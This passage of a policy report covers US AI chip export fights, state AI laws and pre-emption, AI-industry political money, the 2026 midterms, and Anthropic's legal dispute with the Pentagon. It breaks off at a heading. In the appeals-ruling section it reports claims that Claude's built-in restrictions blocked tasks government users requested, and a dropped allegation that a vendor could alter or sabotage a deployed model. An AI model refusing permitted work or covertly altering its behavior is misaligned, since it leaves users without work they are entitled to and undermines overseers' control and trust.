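BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is an unusual statement for a regulator to make about its own rule, and it fits reports of a split within the administration. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relying on CNN, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier that month. The Commerce Department was also under pressure from reports that it had ignored smuggling.

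The timing suggests that the rule may have been meant as enforcement, bargaining, or both. Trump left that day for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) pointed out.

### Huang's case and the case against him

Huang's argument depends largely on software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Huawei loses revenue it needs to improve, and Washington keeps leverage. If Washington cuts them off, Huawei gets a protected home market and can later compete with Nvidia abroad. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America is best served when the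 world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than anyone else. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar case against leaving the Chinese market to Huawei.

China's behavior gives Huang's argument some support. Beijing discouraged purchases of chips that Chinese companies could use, probably because it also thinks that dependence on the United States is dangerous. But this also weakens the case for selling, since Washington cannot make China dependent on American chips if Beijing won't allow it.

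Opponents reply that computing power is what China lacks. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the gap in computing resources almost certainly the largest American advantage. It quotes a Tencent executive who described the shortage of chips and computing resources as his company's most severe problem. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, made the same argument in testimony to a House committee (FDD, 2026). The witness recalled that Huang had told the Financial Times, "China is going to win the AI race," and soon revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind".

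Feith disputed the claim that export controls build up Huawei. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so he expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance in chips whatever Washington does. He also argued that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of American success, because chips sold to China could help Chinese companies train better models and compete with American AI in other countries.

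Production figures support the opponents of chip exports in the short run, because Huawei cannot quickly replace what Nvidia would sell. The benefits Huang predicts would take years to arrive, and Beijing could prevent them. His case would be stronger if Huawei learned to make good chips in large numbers, since American controls would then cost Nvidia sales without denying China much.

Each company's position suits its business. Huang has put the potential Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that offer cheap models, so it gains if they run short of chips. It also needs chips that might otherwise go to China.

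Anthropic's position has nevertheless cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, and it says it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue as a result. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A company that cared only about profit would probably have been more polite to an investor that also sells it chips, so the remark is fairly good evidence that Amodei believes his argument. OpenAI, in which Nvidia has also invested, has taken fewer risks over the issue. Altman called for clear export rules in 2024, but in August 2025 he told reporters that his instinct was that chip controls would not work.

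Amodei believes that democracies must lead, but much of the harm from export controls falls on people in China. Chinese students and hospitals may get worse AI because of the controls. Uyghurs under police surveillance may be safer if the police have less computing power, and people in Taiwan may be safer if the Chinese army has less. An assessment of the policy's effect on humanity would have to weigh the effects on all of these people, but the American debate is mostly about other things.

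### Huang's resignation and return

American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that bought Nvidia chips, for possible chip smuggling to China.

Six days later the board reinstated him unanimously. It cited input from "senior levels" of the government and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Trump, who had publicly urged the reinstatement, told CNBC, "I convinced them," and said Nvidia's falling share price had made them easier to convince. His claim is plausible, since the board mentioned the government's input, but the directors also had a strong financial reason. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day.

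Trump defended the decision as necessary for the company and the American economy. He also worried that China might recruit Huang to run Huawei. The President had no formal power to choose Nvidia's chief executive, but Nvidia depends on his administration for export licenses, so its directors had reason to care what he wanted. Trump owns Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

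### What Huang admitted and what remains an allegation

In June 2026 Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify to the Senate Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, as TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reported. On 3 December he appeared. Senators of both parties asked him about chip diversion, national security and his relationship with Trump, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The main claims had very different standing after the hearing:

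- **Smuggling:** Huang said he now believed, with regret, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) pointed out. He placed the smuggling further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers.
- **Megaspeed:** No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed had refused to let its staff inspect some servers. Huang nevertheless wrote in his statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.
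- **Nvidia's compliance:** Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The department answers to a President who campaigned for Huang's return, so a court or an independent inquiry would settle the matter more convincingly.
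- **Espionage:** Huang said he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information. Beijing called the allegation baseless. American officials' suspicions are public, but proof is not.
- **Political favors:** Huang confirmed that Nvidia gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. The gift came a couple of months before Trump allowed H200 sales, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported. Warren had said in June that Trump's chip policy "sure smells like" bribery, in a statement on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The timing justifies an investigation but does not prove a bargain, because Huang had also been making a policy argument that some of Trump's advisers accepted.

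### Whose national interest?

Huang told senators that "America must win the global AI competition". Hardly anyone in the dispute disagrees with that goal, but agreeing on it does not settle whether to sell H200s to Alibaba.

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, put security first. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren agreed, though she also wants much stricter regulation of AI at home. Huang sees selling older chips to China, if the government permits it, as part of winning. Trump considers all of these things, along with Nvidia's share price, the Treasury's cut and his trade negotiations with Beijing.

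Those negotiations have sometimes taken priority over security. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, so that a Chinese firm could not evade it by buying through a subsidiary. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. A defender of the President could reasonably reply that American factories need Chinese rare earths, and that keeping those factories open is also in the national interest. But this approach makes the limits on chip sales depend partly on what else Trump wants from China at the time.

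So far the executive branch has decided these questions mostly by itself, and Huang mainly needed to persuade the President. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it approves sensitive licenses. Another bill would require chipmakers to add technical measures that detect smuggling. Such laws would have more democratic authority than a bargain between a President and a chief executive, though they would be slower to change as chips improve.

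The Chinese government has had more influence over the policy than any other foreign party, because it could threaten retaliation and refuse the chips. A data-center operator in Malaysia can send the Commerce Department a comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

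## State AI laws, campaign money and federal pre-emption

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written most of the binding American rules for AI developers. Within two months of Trump's inauguration, OpenAI and Google called for the federal government to override some of those rules.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) sent submissions, as did Google with its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

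| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override state rules on frontier-model security for companies that join a voluntary federal program | No request | Override state laws that affect frontier models |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | No request | Keep fair use and similar exceptions |
| Testing | Voluntary, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute | Keep the institute and build federal capacity to test any powerful model | Voluntary evaluations, which other countries would accept |
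| China | Keep strict chip controls and coordinate bans on Chinese AI equipment | Tighten chip controls, including on the H20 | "Balanced" controls that do not put American companies at a disadvantage |

OpenAI proposed to the government that companies voluntarily work with a federal office that tested models and tracked their risks, in return for protection from liability and from some state rules. It complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. That count is weak evidence of a burden, since most bills never pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the only bill OpenAI named, California's SB 1047, in September 2024.

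Its argument about China was better. A state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou, so strict state rules could mostly burden American developers.

OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, and that if American companies lost the fair-use defense to copyright claims, "the race for AI is effectively over". But having to pay authors would raise American companies' costs without necessarily depriving them of data, and OpenAI did not estimate those costs.

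Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if the evidence showed that such risks existed. It also disclosed that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Companies seldom volunteer such risks in their own products when they lobby, although the disclosure also advertised the model's capabilities.

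In two of the submissions, OpenAI and Google asked the US government to put pressure on other governments. OpenAI wanted it to prevent "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies. Google wanted it to deter foreign rules that restrict AI development. Google also proposed that each developer's home government do the security testing and that other countries accept the results. A small country without its own experts might benefit, because American testers could find dangers it would miss, but it would have to trust the American government's judgment of American products.

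All three companies adopted the President's language in their submissions. OpenAI opened with his sentence about global dominance and mentioned its mission only in a note about the company on the last page. Anthropic hoped that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries", and the benefits it described were for Americans. Google, however, wrote that "everyone benefits from AI" under the right policies. Anthropic put no more emphasis on benefits to all humanity than OpenAI did, though a company writing to the American government will naturally stress American interests.

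### What the Action Plan gave them

The plan appeared on 23 July 2025. In their introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the President's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The companies' requests had mixed success:

- **State laws:** The advisers told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related money, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. They also wrote that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". OpenAI and Google got financial pressure on the states but no pre-emption.
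- **Copyright:** The plan has no policy on training data. Trump took the companies' side in his speech at the launch, saying that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book. That left the question of fair use to the courts.
- **Testing:** CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would evaluate frontier models for security risks in partnership with their developers. This gave all three companies most of what they wanted. Anthropic would have liked public reporting requirements as well.
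- **China:** The plan called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. But the administration had just agreed to license the H20, the chip Anthropic most wanted to keep from China.
- **Exports:** The plan's offer of American AI to allies left out a condition that OpenAI had proposed, under which countries would commit to democratic AI principles to get the easiest access.

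As Anthropic wrote, many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but this does not show that the company persuaded anyone. The administration already wanted faster permits for power plants and more AI in government, and thousands of other people had sent in ideas. Company influence more plausibly explains the survival of the federal testing institute. Trump had revoked Biden's safety order on his first day, and officials could easily have closed the institute too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all asked for a federal office that tests models.

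### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had rejected a much stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put into Trump's tax and spending bill. They chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and both Kratsios and Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

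Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that it would block state laws that protect children online. She agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1 on 1 July.

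Cantwell said that Congress "can’t just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much senators agreed with her. Once the compromise had failed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

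Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, calling a ten-year ban "too blunt an instrument". It said it preferred a single national standard, but it did not want to stop the states from acting if Congress did nothing. Its opposition put it at odds with the White House and much of its own industry, and is better evidence of conviction than anything in its March submission.

The case for pre-emption deserves more consideration than it got that night. A developer sells the same model in every state and cannot easily train a different one for each. The strictest large state can therefore set policy for the whole country, even though a Texan cannot vote in California. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also harder for a start-up than for a company with a large legal department. The main objection is that the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, which would have reduced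 Californians' say over AI without giving Texans any more.

### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that state laws create a patchwork, force "ideological bias" into models and reach beyond state borders. His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models give false answers. He gave his officials these tasks:

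- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce also had to withhold some broadband money from states on that list. The money comes from a $42.45 billion program for high-speed internet, as TechInformed explains, and the condition applies to the part that does not pay for building networks.
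- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state could keep its law and still qualify if it promised not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law.
- The President's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress. It would leave states free to protect children, to regulate data centers in most respects and to decide how their own agencies use AI.

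An order like this cannot void a state law. The Constitution places itself, treaties and federal laws, normally acts of Congress, above state law. A federal agency can sometimes displace a state rule by regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power. An executive order binds only federal agencies, so to stop California from enforcing a law, the Justice Department has to sue and convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a valid federal rule. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress".

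Some of the legal arguments Trump listed are stronger than others. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden it too heavily. But in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike should be at least as hard to attack. It is also difficult to prove that a state law conflicts with existing federal rules, because few of those rules deal with AI models. A free-speech challenge to a law that forces companies to publish information may have a better chance, depending on what they have to publish.

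The funding conditions are also limited, because Congress controls federal spending and agencies can add only conditions that it has authorized. The Supreme Court also expects a condition to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The need to relate to that purpose probably explains why Trump told the Commerce Department to describe how a patchwork of AI laws would harm broadband projects. He wrote that the department should withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

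The order could still change what states do before any judge has ruled, because a governor who expects a lawsuit and the loss of a grant may sign a weaker bill, or none.

### States, courts and Congress in 2026

The largest states kept their laws. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order.

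Colorado was more vulnerable. In April 2026 Musk's xAI sued to block the state law that Trump had singled out, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit was only one reason, since the governor had long had doubts about the law and the legislature had already delayed it.

In Congress, supporters of pre-emption had to offer more and more in exchange for it. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered only laws "targeting the development of AI models" and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks,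 according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year.

House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A power to block models would go far beyond the "minimally burdensome" national standard that Trump's December order had called for.

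People outside the United States have a stake in this fight, although nobody in it represents them. Companies usually offer the same model in Kenya as in California, so California's law gives Kenyan users some protection. Anyone can also read the safety plans the law requires companies to publish. If Congress overrode state laws without an equivalent federal rule, people abroad would lose these protections along with Californians. If it passed the stronger Senate version, they might be safer, although a power to block models could also cut off their access.

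### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its quarrel with the White House became personal two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about why advanced AI frightened him. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture is when a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

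Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. SB 53's main requirements do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He listed areas of agreement with the administration, including Anthropic's praise for the Action Plan and its work for the Defense Department, and repeated that he preferred a federal standard to state laws.

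The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but not to a subtler version of Sacks's argument. SB 53 requires large developers to do roughly what Anthropic already did voluntarily, so the law added little burden for Anthropic and gave official approval to its way of working. But it gave Anthropic little advantage over its two strongest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they also had voluntary safety frameworks, as Anthropic had pointed out in July.

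Anthropic's support for regulation also made Sacks, a senior White House adviser, hostile to the company while it was selling to the government. A company that only wanted an advantage would probably have looked for a less risky one. Sacks's position suited the venture capitalists and start-ups he had worked with before he joined the administration, but that does not make it wrong either.

### Who gave what

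The companies and their executives also spent money on politics, some of it on Trump and some on the dispute over state laws.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, personally | Trump's 2025 inaugural committee | $1 million | Federal filing |
| Google, Meta and Nvidia | The same committee | $1 million each | Federal filing |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., which supports Trump | $25 million | Federal filing |
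| Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | The group's own total |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic's announcement |

MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. The Brockmans' September 2025 gift to MAGA Inc. was about a quarter of what the committee raised in the second half of that year. Brockman gave as a private citizen, not on OpenAI's behalf. He told WIRED in February 2026 that his political giving served the mission of making AI benefit everyone.

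That explanation is difficult to test, because a donor who wanted favors would have reason to offer the same one. The mission is also little guide to choosing an American party. Someone in Peru who will live with the effects of AI might have preferred that the $25 million go to the other side, or to something other than American politics.

Leading the Future supports candidates who want light, uniform national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and stricter controls on chip exports. The gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised in 2025. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, lead Public First Action,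 and both groups back candidates from both parties. By September the two groups had spent so heavily that Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, asked whether AI money would split the Democrats.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to give, as it did for opposing chip sales to China. Its gift and Brockman's were both attempts to shape the rules for their own industry. They differ mainly in what the donors wanted and who received the money. Brockman gave to a committee loyal to the President, whose administration awards contracts and licenses, while Anthropic paid for congressional election campaigns.

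Public filings show who gave, how much and when, but not what a donor asked for or what an official did in response. The timing is evidence that the Brockmans did not simply buy policy with their gift to MAGA Inc. Sacks and Kratsios were already fighting state AI laws in June 2025, months before the gift, so it cannot have created that policy. Two months after the gift, Sacks also rejected the idea of a federal backstop for OpenAI.

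Donations could still get a donor's calls returned, or make an official hesitate before attacking the donor, and these favors leave few records. In a March 2026 message to employees about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not donated to Trump. After the message leaked, he apologized for its tone. He may have been right about the donations, but Anthropic had also opposed the White House on state laws and chip exports, and nobody outside the administration can tell how much each mattered. Emails and meeting records would be much better evidence.

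US law forbids foreigners to donate to American election campaigns, a sensible rule for protecting a democracy from outside interference. Both sides of the campaign over AI therefore raised their money from Americans and spent it on persuading Americans.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent in the campaign. Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, data centers' effect on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

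Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, distinguishes between AI's role in the election, the results of AI questions on the ballot, and the election's effect on policy. Although AI was prominent in speeches, the newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that it did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

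Those records are a weak measure of what the money achieved. A group that backs candidates in safe seats can claim many victories without changing any result, and a national swing to the Democrats would improve the record of any group that backed more Democrats. But the results suggest that Leading the Future's money did not make opposition to state rules a winning cause.

*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), published the day after the election, reported that the result had upset Republican plans to override state AI laws. Republicans will no longer be able to attach a moratorium to a budget bill and pass it with their own votes. In Transformer's view, strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. A compromise would probably resemble the Senate draft, combining the pre-emption that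 AI companies want with the real safety duties that their critics want.

Democrats will be able to investigate without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, and advised companies to use the last weeks of the old Congress to review their past dealings with the government and their document-retention rules. WilmerHale's *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026) predicted that Democrats would concentrate on affordability, perceived corruption and oversight of the administration. Investigators could therefore obtain some of the emails and meeting records that would show whether donors got anything for their money.

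WilmerHale also warned companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, federal regulators and state attorneys general. Under Trump, AI companies had often made promises to the White House that carried no stated penalty, such as the March 2026 pledge on electricity costs. From January, committees with subpoena power can ask whether the companies kept those promises.

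## Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on military use

Anthropic's most damaging dispute with the administration began over two uses of its Claude models that the company would not allow in its military contracts: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

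### Defense work before the dispute

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

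Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two disputed uses. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

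### The demand and the refusal

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the last two. The talks continued by email into the new year, and then the dispute escalated quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.
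- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.
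- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws. The next day his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

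Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved mainly because current models are too unreliable. He offered to help the department improve the models, but it declined.

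The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, DW reported. If so, the limits would hardly have restricted the military. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the department's last offer contained "legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will. The department did not want a supplier's contract to restrict uses that the law allowed. The underlying dispute was over who would decide borderline cases.

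### What the blacklisting did

Agencies obeyed within hours. State Department staff received one message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the orders, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

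Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the two laws require. On 26 March Lin suspended most of the government's measures. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

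| Measure | Who had to obey it | Position after the September 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company doing business with the military | Unlawful; the government conceded that it had no legal basis |
| Designation under section 3252, from a 2010 law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
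| Designation under section 4713, from a 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld on appeal; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Nobody at the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the argument became public. The orders came one day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

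The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years and the private talks had stayed polite.

She also found that the designation did not fit the 2010 law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or secretly tamper with it, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail, as the law requires. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it.

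Michael had warned in his four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

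Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The outcomes differed partly because the 2018 act covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Before the ruling, the department had stressed that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

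Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Their reasoning had four main parts:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.
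- The company and the department had disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was under way.
- The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. The designation therefore did not punish speech.
- Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

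Katsas concluded that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar events. In the example the government gave her, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to another contractor, but Amodei then told the department that he had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but better evidence that a supplier's rules can cause uncertainty at a bad moment, which the majority thought was enough.

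Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. On her reading, the department could stop buying Claude but could not use this law to exclude it. Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar argument at the May hearing, saying the department could simply decline to buy a product that did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

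On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch, but three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The designation remains in force.

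### What rivals accepted

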